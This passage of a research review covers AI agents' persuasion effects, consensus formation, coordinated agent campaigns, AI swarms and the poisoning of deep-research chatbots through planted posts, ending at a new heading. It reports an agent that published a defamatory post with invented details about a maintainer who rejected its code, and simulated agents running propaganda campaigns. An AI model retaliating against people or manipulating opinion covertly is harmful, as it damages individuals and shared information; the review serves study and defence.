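The finding is a limited guide to the effects of AI agents. The study was observational, and its survey could have missed a small effect. People ran the Russian accounts and mostly used them to broadcast posts, while an AI agent can reply to someone who has never heard of it and keep the conversation going. That could spread exposure more evenly, though nobody has measured whether it does.

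The other obstacle is attention, because participants in the experiments had agreed to read and answer, while users of a social network scroll past most of what they see. Even Grok's public replies, which users ask for, typically get few views. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up such demanding political conversations outside a survey. Short replies may also be much less persuasive, because the most persuasive chatbots made more than 20 checkable claims per conversation, and a 40-word forum comment has room for two or three.

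Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey experiment's effect would remain in the real world, using unskippable YouTube ads as the example. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If the effect of the 200-word message from GPT-4.5 shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 6.9 points to about 1 point at the median estimate and to less than 0.1 points at the lowest. This is a rough projection, since the experts were judging video ads, not forum posts.

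### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues used these discounts to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. When people paid attention, the two were about equally persuasive. The tuition chatbot had nearly the same effect as a three-minute video of a teacher. In a second experiment, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The difference in cost therefore depends on how much money it takes to get someone's attention.

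They divided the cost of reaching a person by the share of people reached who would change their minds and still hold the new view about a month later. They estimated the chatbot's cost of reaching a person by recruiting people to talk to it.

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskippable YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
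| Meta ad offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Paid participants on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The calculation favours the chatbot because Chen and colleagues assumed that the ads would keep only 1% of their survey effect in a real campaign, the lowest expert estimate, and that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median estimate of 14%, the ads would persuade 0.7% of viewers and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues chose 1% because earlier field experiments found that real campaigns persuade very few people and that experts overestimate persuasion. But the chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside a survey as well. If it halved, the chatbot would cost $96 to $148 per persuaded voter and lose most or all of its advantage, even with the ads held at 1%.

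The method is also hard to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would win about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered payment, and only 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing that ad to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win about 21,000. Both ad campaigns would win between four and five votes per 10,000 people reached.

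These figures are for chatbots that people choose to open. An agent that replies in an existing thread still costs money to run, but it doesn't have to advertise for an audience, and Chen and colleagues say that flooding social media might be cheaper. They also warn that people may come to trust a chatbot they talk to regularly, an effect that a study of one short conversation can't measure.

### The missing field evidence

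None of these studies randomly assigned people in a real online discussion to receive replies from an agent, replies from a person or no replies, and then measured their opinions weeks later. Such an experiment would show whether the effects still occur when people are scrolling, seeing competing posts and reading short messages. It should also survey people who only read the thread, since they usually outnumber those who reply.

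Such a study could be done with the consent of volunteers, who would agree that some accounts they meet over several months may belong to an AI, without learning which ones. A separate survey would ask about their opinions. The volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary users, but Chen and colleagues' result suggests that this would not change the effect much. The topics should include products and local issues, on which people hold weaker views. The agents should run on current models, because the persuasion experiments described here mostly used models from 2024 and 2025.

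The main difficulty is the number of participants needed. In the US election experiment, participants' final answers typically differed by about 10.5 points from what their first answers predicted. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 7,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect. Answers given weeks apart vary more, so a longer study would need even more people. University researchers would struggle to recruit that many volunteers for months, but a large platform could do it easily.

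## What happens when many agents take part at once?

In small experiments, people start to adapt to agents once there are enough of them in a group. Most of the persuasion studies described earlier paired one chatbot with one person. In a thread with several agents, readers also see accounts that agree with each other and may take that agreement as evidence, and the agents read and answer one another. Researchers have studied this in small mixed groups, in simulations and on sites with no human members. They haven't measured whether a large population of agents has changed opinions on an ordinary platform.

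### Groups that mix people and agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of agents in groups of 24. (A different team ran the tuition experiment.) For 40 rounds, everyone described the same abstract figure in one English sentence. Each round, the software paired participants at random and showed them each other's sentences, with a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned people more money. Participants knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

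| Agents in the group | People in the group | Similarity of sentences in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 |

A few agents seem to have helped people agree. When agents made up a third or half of the group, it agreed less, and at three-quarters it agreed strongly again, but on the agents' wording. The final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with 12.5% agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 75%. People in the 75% group also agreed less with the final description, even though they ended up using it.

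The agents had an advantage from the start because their sentences resembled each other more than people's did, even before anyone had exchanged a word. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' shared model. They also report that when agents were a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the final vocabulary, after adjusting for group size. On this adjusted measure, 50% would mean that the average agent and the average person contributed equally.

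After the game, each person reviewed nine exchanges, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. People were about 0.46 points less willing to adopt a sentence from a partner they judged to be AI, after adjusting for how close the sentence was to their own and to the group's average. This gap shrank as the share of agents grew, and it reversed in the group with 75% agents, where people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt a sentence from a partner they took for an AI. The researchers attribute the reversal to pressure to conform, which outweighed the dislike of AI because agents' wording had become the group's norm.

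The reversal is based on six people and at most 54 ratings, and participants may have guessed that a partner was an AI partly because they disliked the sentence. The dip in the middle of the table is also uncertain, since there was only one group at each level and the statistical tests compare individuals within groups. When the researchers repeated the 33.3% condition with a smaller model, similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.534. They think the weaker model could not keep its descriptions consistent, but two groups could also differ that much by chance. The direction of adaptation is better supported, since people moved towards the agents' wording more than agents moved towards people's in all three groups where agents made up a third or more.

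### Three agents against one person

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people each joined a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Before the chat and after each of its four rounds, participants gave their opinion on a statement and said how confident they were in that opinion. In one condition, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, one agent disagreed and two agreed. The third condition started the same way, but one of the two supportive agents changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

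On factual statements, a united majority moved opinions fastest and furthest. Its effect was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than that of a growing majority, a medium to large difference. A lone dissenter produced the smallest and slowest changes. The growing majority mainly affected confidence, which rose late and ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than with a lone dissenter. Changes were smaller and less consistent on value questions, such as policy preferences.

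Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among agents acts as a signal independent of what they say. Their design can't show that, because three opponents also make more opposing arguments than one, and more good arguments give participants a reason to change their minds regardless of how many agents make them.

When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. Others dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and trusted the dissenter. An operator with many accounts would therefore do better to have some of them disagree, as IntelEye's accounts posted on both sides of the argument about Netanyahu.

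In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested whether AI agents, rather than people, are more likely to believe a claim when reports of it come from several publishers instead of one. The agents saw three reports that all relied on the same unsupported source. They wrongly treated the claim as verified 78.3% of the time when several publishers had issued the reports and 75.0% of the time when one had, a difference that could be chance. The agents ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and were wrong so often in both cases that extra publishers had little room to raise the error rate.

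### Why dependent voices mislead

Three publishers that copy one source add no evidence to it. In most real threads, members' information only partly overlaps. A standard formula in statistics measures how much this overlap reduces the total evidence.

Suppose *N* riders each estimate how many kilometres a brake pad lasts. Every estimate has an error with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two riders have a correlation of *r*. The average of all the estimates then has this variance:

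variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*) / *N*

The average of *n* independent riders would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the thread is worth:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation *r* between opinions is 0, every opinion counts in full, and if it is 1, the whole thread counts as a single opinion. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 comments count as 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent ones. Adding another 9,000 comments barely changes this, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, here 10. A reader who treats the 1,000 comments as independent will think the average is about ten times as precise as it is.

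People's errors correlate too, for instance when many riders have watched the same video review. Agents probably raise the correlation even without any intent to deceive, because thousands of personal agents may run on the same few models. At the start of Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, agents wrote similar sentences, although similar wording doesn't prove that they would make the same mistakes.

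Agents can also drown out existing information. Suppose a thread has 100 riders with independent errors and 900 agents that all share one error, and each opinion has variance σ². A reader who averages every opinion gives the agents 90% of the weight, and the average has a variance of about 0.81σ². That makes it about as informative as 1.2 independent opinions, while the riders' average alone would be as informative as 100. A reader who could identify the agents could ignore them and keep all the information from the riders.

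The formula assumes that each comment is an honest estimate with some error. If a manufacturer's agents all overstate the life of the pads, they bias the average, and more comments from them push it further towards their figure.

### How a fixed minority could pull opinion

Repeated exposure might give a small group of agents more influence than its size suggests. A simple model shows how. It belongs to a family of averaging models that includes the DeGroot model. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, describe the DeGroot model as updating each person's opinion to a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions.

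In each round, people move 10% of the way towards the average opinion they see. Agents that never change their view supply 5% of that average. If people's average view is *x* and the agents' view is *a*, people see 0.95*x* + 0.05*a*, which lies 5% of the way from their view to the agents'. They move a tenth of that distance, so each round closes 0.5% of the gap:

gap after *t* rounds = starting gap × 0.995^*t*

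The gap halves after about 138 rounds, when 0.995^*t* = 0.5. If people start at 50 on a 100-point scale and the agents stay at 90, people move only to 50.2 in the first round, which is too small a change to notice. At one round a day, they would reach 70 after about four and a half months.

This is an illustration, and several of its assumptions make the effect too strong. The most important is that people have no attachment to their original view, so even one stubborn agent among a million people would eventually bring everyone to its view. If people also move 1% of the way back towards their starting view each round, the drift stops a third of the way to the agents' view, at about 63. Moving 10% of the way in every round is also a lot for someone scrolling past posts. If people moved only 1%, without the pull back to their starting view, closing half the gap would take nearly 1,400 rounds.

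The model also gives everyone the same exposure, while 1% of users saw most of the Russian posts in 2016. It leaves out news, opposing campaigns and moderators who remove accounts, and people in it give an agent's opinion as much weight as a person's.

This calculation could understate the effect because it assumes that agents with 5% of the accounts write 5% of the posts, and they may write much more. If agents supplied half of what people saw, half the gap would close in about 14 rounds.

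The group experiment gives some reason to doubt that being stubborn always works. When agents made up 33.3% of the group and Chen and colleagues told them to keep their own wording, the final similarity was 9.6% lower than without that instruction. The stubborn agents gained influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group as a whole agreed less.

### Tipping points in groups of agents

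Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested fixed minorities in all-agent groups. Software repeatedly picked two agents, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five exchanges and were not told they belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 also settled on a single letter.

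Groups settled on some letters much more often than others even when individual agents had no preference for them, so a test of one agent alone would have missed this bias. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. By the third exchange they chose M 56.3% of the time, because swapping M and Q in an agent's history did not simply swap its odds of choosing each letter. Agents then met M more often in successful exchanges, and the group settled on it.

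The researchers then added agents that always chose the losing letter. With enough of these agents, everyone switched to that letter; otherwise the group stayed mixed. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker letter without any such agents. Theoretical models put the threshold between 10% and 40%, and a laboratory experiment with people found 25%.

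The averaging model has no such threshold, since any fixed minority pulls people a little in every round. Which description fits better probably depends on what is spreading. The letter game rewards only matching, so it resembles the adoption of a slang word or hashtag. A rider deciding whether a brake is dangerous has more reason to resist influence than an agent choosing between Q and M.

Cau and colleagues studied opinions by linking 100 agents in networks and having neighbours debate whether a ship remains the same ship after someone has replaced all its parts. An agent that accepted its neighbour's argument moved one step towards that neighbour's opinion on a seven-point scale, and an agent that rejected the argument moved one step away. The researchers compared two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, in networks where agents met opponents either often or rarely.

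Llama agents drifted towards agreeing with the statement, especially when they often met opponents. Gemma agents hardly moved until their prompts included the spread of opinions among their neighbours. In one test where agents could see their neighbours' opinions, 90 Llama agents began by strongly disagreeing and 10 by strongly agreeing. Most ended up agreeing, except in networks where they met only like-minded agents. The minority probably won because models tend to accept positive statements, a bias that Cau and colleagues designed the test to examine, since the minority wasn't stubborn and majority pressure would have worked against it. A simulated society that runs on one model may therefore mostly reflect that model's biases.

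### A year on Chirper.ai

Hashemi and Macy studied agents on Chirper.ai, the network for AI accounts only, between April 2023 and May 2024. The agents could post and follow each other freely, and they usually started with a "backstory" that set out their character. Agents were 1.9 times as likely to follow similar agents as random ones. Over a year, the similarity between connected agents grew about sixfold, while their posts moved away from their backstories.

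Social influence could explain this, but so could every agent drifting towards the model's default style, which would have made connected agents more alike without any influence between them. As noted earlier, the agents' posts also became easier to recognise as AI, which fits the second explanation. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive and don't claim to have established the cause.

About 31% of the agents wrote at least one toxic post, and hostility towards humans was among the main themes. The site was more polarised than human networks on one measure, scoring 0.78 against 0.33 to 0.42, but agents sorted themselves into political camps less than people do, scoring 0.13 against 0.58. A simple instruction to consider a post's harm made agents 43% less willing to reshare a toxic post, though the researchers measured only the agents' answers, not their later posts.

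### How far people steered Moltbook

Two large studies of Moltbook describe its social life differently. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, objected when others broke a community's norms, and wrote more hostile replies in threads that began with hostile posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) concludes that votes carried little signal and that agents rarely returned each other's attention or argued. Both can be true, because hostility can spread within the few threads that contain any. *MoltNet* also reports that agents usually dropped out of a conflict instead of escalating it. Both studies found that an agent's stated character poorly predicted its posts.

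*Form Without Function* attributes much of the site's behaviour to its instructions. Hard limits changed behaviour overnight, but the agents largely ignored softer guidance. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same whatever the instructions were, so they probably come from the models.

The most famous posts on Moltbook, in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion or declared humanity obsolete, seem to have come largely from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* tests this using the timing of agents' posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular times. The test divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. It classifies the agent as autonomous if the result is below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it is above 1.

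Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four traced back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one traced back to the site's own design, and one had mixed origins.

The 54.8% figure may be too high. The site went offline for about 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after, would have 18 gaps of four hours and one of about 48. Unless the calculation excludes the long gap, that agent would score about 1.6, well into the human-influenced range. An agent may also wake on schedule but post only sometimes, which makes its timing look less regular.

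Other evidence of human steering doesn't depend on timing. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the platform intervened.

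Even an agent that runs entirely on its timer follows files that a person wrote, so *When Agents Talk* compares it to a "programmable persona". People read the agent's posts as the machine's own behaviour, which gives the person behind it a "deniability shield", according to Esteban Ponce de León of DFR Lab, cited in *The Repost #09* (2026), a newsletter on misinformation from Australia's RMIT University.

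### Agents that share a campaign

Moltbook's agents mostly had no common aim. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do have one, using a simulated network similar to X with 50 agents. Ten were operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users, and half of them leaned towards the campaign's message. Some operators knew only the goal. Others also knew who their teammates were, and a third set knew their teammates and could vote on a shared strategy every five rounds.

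| Measure | Goal only | Knew their teammates | Voted on strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity between operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Original posts that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

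Orlando and colleagues stress that naming the teammates produced nearly as much coordination as the strategy votes did. However, operators that knew only the goal already sent 82% of their re-shares to each other, compared with 18% expected by chance. They could presumably recognise each other's posts by the hashtag. The researchers say that the agents received no explicit coordination guidelines, but according to their appendix, the prompt naming the teammates added explicit instructions for coordination. This makes the rise from 82% to 96% with that prompt much less surprising.

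The campaign gained re-shares but didn't reach a more varied audience. The researchers ran each condition only three times, with one model, and the ordinary users were LLMs, which could use a hashtag without supporting the campaign. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says in the article that such campaigns are already technically possible, but notes that the study was only a simulation. The study is good evidence that software can run a coordinated campaign without a person choosing each post, but it doesn't show whether people would believe the campaign.

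### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in Science, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that campaigns run by such swarms could do serious damage. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They list five advances that make swarms more dangerous than older botnets. There is evidence for each advance, but usually in a weaker form than they envisage.

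| Advance | What researchers have shown | What remains a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid coordination | Ten simulated operators shared tactics without a person directing them | One operator running thousands of personas on a real platform |
| Mapping and entering communities | Covert agents on r/ChangeMyView tailored arguments to individual posters | Agents finding vulnerable communities and infiltrating them at scale |
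| Passing for many different people | The fox8 bots escaped an established bot detector | Hiding a large network's coordination from a platform that is looking for it |
| Improving by trial and error | Choosing the best of several draft replies made chatbots more persuasive | Millions of live tests that steer public opinion |
| Constant presence | Agents on Chirper.ai posted for a year, and those on r/ChangeMyView for four months | Slow changes to a community's language and identity |

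The main way many agents can do harm is by creating synthetic consensus. Agents spread a claim in many separate communities and like each other's posts, so readers see agreement among people who seem to have nothing in common. Readers then change their opinions to fit what their peers seem to think, and repeat the claim themselves. The crowd's judgement gets worse because its members no longer form their opinions independently.

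Operators already do the first part of this, as with the networks that commented on their own posts. Lee and Lee's small group chats support the next part, that readers follow apparent agreement, though people in those chats knew nothing about the agents except what the agents said. The loss of information follows mathematically because the voices aren't independent, but its size on a real platform is unknown because no one knows what share of the posts a swarm would supply or how many readers it would fool.

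Schroeder and colleagues describe several other ways swarms could do harm. Swarms could tell each community a different story, so that groups no longer share the facts they would need to compromise. They could harass a journalist or politician with thousands of personas until the target withdraws from public life. They could discourage people from voting, or spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until emergency measures seem acceptable. They could also contaminate the text that future AI models learn from. For most of these, the article gives a plausible mechanism but no measurements of a swarm doing it.

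Some of the harm could come from how people react to swarms of agents. People who suspect that much of a platform is fake may retreat to private groups or trust only celebrities and verified accounts, leaving ordinary users with a smaller audience. Others may accuse real people of being bots to discredit them. Some operators might want their swarms to be discovered, because that also spreads distrust.

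The article calls all of these routes "conditional claims". They depend on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check where messages come from. The article also names trends that could limit these routes, including a move to smaller communities and renewed reliance on verified news outlets. Platforms also have a commercial reason to act before users leave in large numbers.

Sceptics can point out that the Russian campaign of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that campaign, and that AI removes the limits on cost and speed they faced. This is a reason to expect more posts and faster adjustment, but campaigns would still have to get readers' attention.

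Programming experts told the New York Times that much of Moltbook's chatter looked impressive but was meaningless, according to RMIT's newsletter. *Form Without Function* similarly found that Moltbook had the structure of a social network but little of its function. Moltbook is weak evidence against swarms, though, because a swarm by definition has a shared goal and memory, while most of Moltbook's agents had no shared goal and poor memories. RMIT also notes that at least one cybersecurity firm believes swarms are already here. The Iranian network described earlier may be the closest known case, but Meta says the network's operators produced the content.

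The coordination detection described earlier may also work against swarms. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, operators' posts had a similarity of at least 0.89, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to respond by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. Luceri told Ballon that platforms may hesitate to remove bots aggressively because doing so would lower their active user counts.

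With one change, the consent-based field experiment proposed earlier for single agents could test the core of the swarm argument. Some volunteers would see one account make three arguments for a claim, and others would see three accounts make one argument each. Any difference in their opinions weeks later would come from the apparent number of people, the part of synthetic consensus that Lee and Lee's experiment could not isolate.

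## What happens to the information people and AI models rely on?

Agents could damage shared information without persuading anyone. They could send volunteers more material than they can check, plant text that AI models later repeat, or make people so suspicious that they stop posting or stop believing what they read. Volunteers already complain of overload, and companies plant posts for chatbots to pick up. There is much less evidence that suspicion is making people withdraw.

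### More submissions than volunteers can check

An agent can write a forum post, an encyclopedia article or a piece of code in seconds, but a person may need an hour to find out that it is wrong. If a forum's moderators can check a total of 240 items a day and people submit 200, the moderators keep up. If agents then add 100 items a day, a third of the new total, the backlog grows by 60 a day. After 30 days it holds 1,800 items, and anyone who submits a post, person or agent, waits seven and a half days for a decision.

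Real backlogs don't grow forever, because people give up or moderators check less carefully. A detector could also help, but it would have to remove at least 60 of the 100 agent items without review, since it saves little time if a moderator checks everything it flags. With 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, it would remove 90 agent items and two items from people, leaving 208, which moderators could easily handle. Detectors perform much worse than that on short posts.

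The best-documented case of overload involves matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes being one of its volunteer maintainers. After a surge of low-quality code written with AI, the project began requiring every contribution to involve a person who understands the code. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", a label projects use for easy tasks that newcomers can learn on. Shambaugh closed the request.

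The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had looked through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. It later posted an apology but kept sending code to other projects. According to Shambaugh, a news article about the incident then included quotes made up by AI.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed to have sent only replies of five to ten words and not to have read the post before it appeared, but nobody can verify this account. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that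 a person was posing as an AI.

Shambaugh gives no figures for the surge, but Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI "slop" and only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. People must have written many of the other reports that identified no real vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. But in autumn 2025 a researcher using AI tools sent Stenberg a long list of real faults, so the number of submissions is a problem mainly when most of them are bad. Maintainers of other projects have similar complaints, and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* mentions AI slop in the Linux kernel's documentation.

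English Wikipedia reduced the work of checking articles. In August 2025 its editors agreed that administrators could immediately delete unreviewed AI articles that showed signs such as citations to sources that don't exist, without the usual week of discussion. This rule catches careless users, but it would miss an agent that checks its citations.

It is unclear how much AI text Wikipedia contains. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites an estimate by Brooks and colleagues that roughly 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain some. But the 2024 estimate was for newly created articles, so the share of the whole encyclopedia was probably much lower. Wikipedia also had serious hoaxes before LLMs. One editor on Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, and nobody exposed them for more than a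 decade.

Moderators can also cut their workload by banning a whole subject. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that r/Biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators blamed a flood of AI use, growing interest in peptides, and companies that posted there to influence chatbots. The ban blocks planted posts, but it also stops members from sharing honest experiences of drugs that companies are still selling.

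### Posts planted for chatbots

A planted post can reach a chatbot's users in two ways. Chatbots with web search fetch pages when someone asks a question, so a post can affect answers soon after a search engine lists it, but only until it disappears. Developers may also include the post in the training text for a later model. That takes longer, and deleting the post afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

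The marketers with hidden Reddit accounts described earlier mostly want the quick effect. When someone asks a chatbot which brake pads to buy, the chatbot may find a planted thread and answer that Reddit users recommend a certain brand. The buyer never sees the account, its history or the replies that disagreed. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have deals to use Reddit's content, according to Deccan Chronicle. Novaknown puts the reported value of Google's deal at $60 million a year.

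Zhang and colleagues tested how easily this could work on deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and investments. User-written pages, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17% to 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. The same few pages often came up for many questions, so one planted comment could affect the answers to all of them.

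The researchers then added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to one such page, working inside their own software and posting nothing on real sites. When the search returned the altered page, the three systems mentioned the invented name in 38% to 51% of their reports. The abstract gives these figures as shares of all reports, but the search didn't always return the page, and the share across all runs was 22% to 37%. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements, one system recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

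These numbers are worrying, but the test was easier for the attacker than real life would be, because no moderator could remove the comment and no user could vote it down or object to it. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't run the experiment on OpenAI's or Google's systems without putting false claims on the live web.

Ignoring all user-written pages would stop the manipulation, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it lowers the quality of reports. Their automatic ratings fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they think the ratings miss the value of first-hand experience. This is plausible, since a forum may be the only place where anyone has described a particular squealing brake. Filtering out suspicious text worked badly because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. A filter that removes odd-looking writing would therefore remove real people's posts and keep the planted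 ones.

Reddit uses LLMs to find fake conversations started by marketers, according to Vivek (2026) in *Reddit's AI is hunting brands that dress marketing slop up*, and MediaPost reports that Reddit's AI tools reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. Manic (2026), in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, argues that planting posts works now but will not for long, and compares it to buying links to rise in search results, which Google's Penguin update penalised in 2012. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because bought links formed patterns that Google could detect across the whole web, whereas a single planted recommendation looks like an ordinary opinion. A company that plants hundreds of recommendations, or buys votes for them, would leave more traces.

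### LLM grooming and gaps in coverage

Governments may try the same thing with news. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It produces nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, argued that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI models, not human readers. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing claims in bulk so that models will learn or retrieve them. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes a report the next month by the monitoring company NewsGuard, which found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

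Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition of false claims. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site. Almost all of those 34 answers responded to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories on subjects reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers conclude that these gaps in credible coverage, or "data voids", explain the citations better than grooming does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim to flag it as disinformation.

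The study is small, and the two explanations overlap more than its title suggests. A network trying to influence chatbots would do best to publish on subjects nobody else covers, so finding Pravda's influence in those gaps doesn't rule out a deliberate effort. The study does show that ordinary questions about well-covered news rarely led chatbots to Pravda in April 2025.

Later tests show how much the choice of questions matters. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a study it commissioned that deliberately asked about topics with gaps in the available information. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and about 70% of each model's answers repeated the claim. Repeating a claim can be harmless if the answer says who made it and that nobody has confirmed it. Claude presented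 the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence of it.

The results of a test by the think tank Demos fall between these. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified claims by a sanctioned Russian propaganda outfit, and 52% rebutted them.

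The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), complicates both explanations. It analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four AI assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most were to overt Russian state media and institutions, and they did not increase before the vote, which is evidence against a coordinated campaign. They were also most common on well-documented topics, so gaps in coverage can't be the main cause.

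The most likely cause is that the assistants search in the language of the question, and Russian state media publish a lot in Russian. An earlier test, ISD's *Talking Points*, found that language made little difference, but it covered only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The answers about Latvia were generally factual, so a citation to state media didn't usually mean the answer was false.

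Those studies mostly concern what chatbots find when they search. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on training. It reports six studies, including audits of training text, training experiments and tests of commercial models. Models were more favourable towards governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but together with the training experiments it makes a good case that governments already influence models through the text they control. Waight and colleagues did not set out to measure deliberate grooming. A government that controls most of a country's news can supply much of the text in its language, while the Pravda network's English-language sites compete with the rest of the English-language web.

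### When models learn from other models

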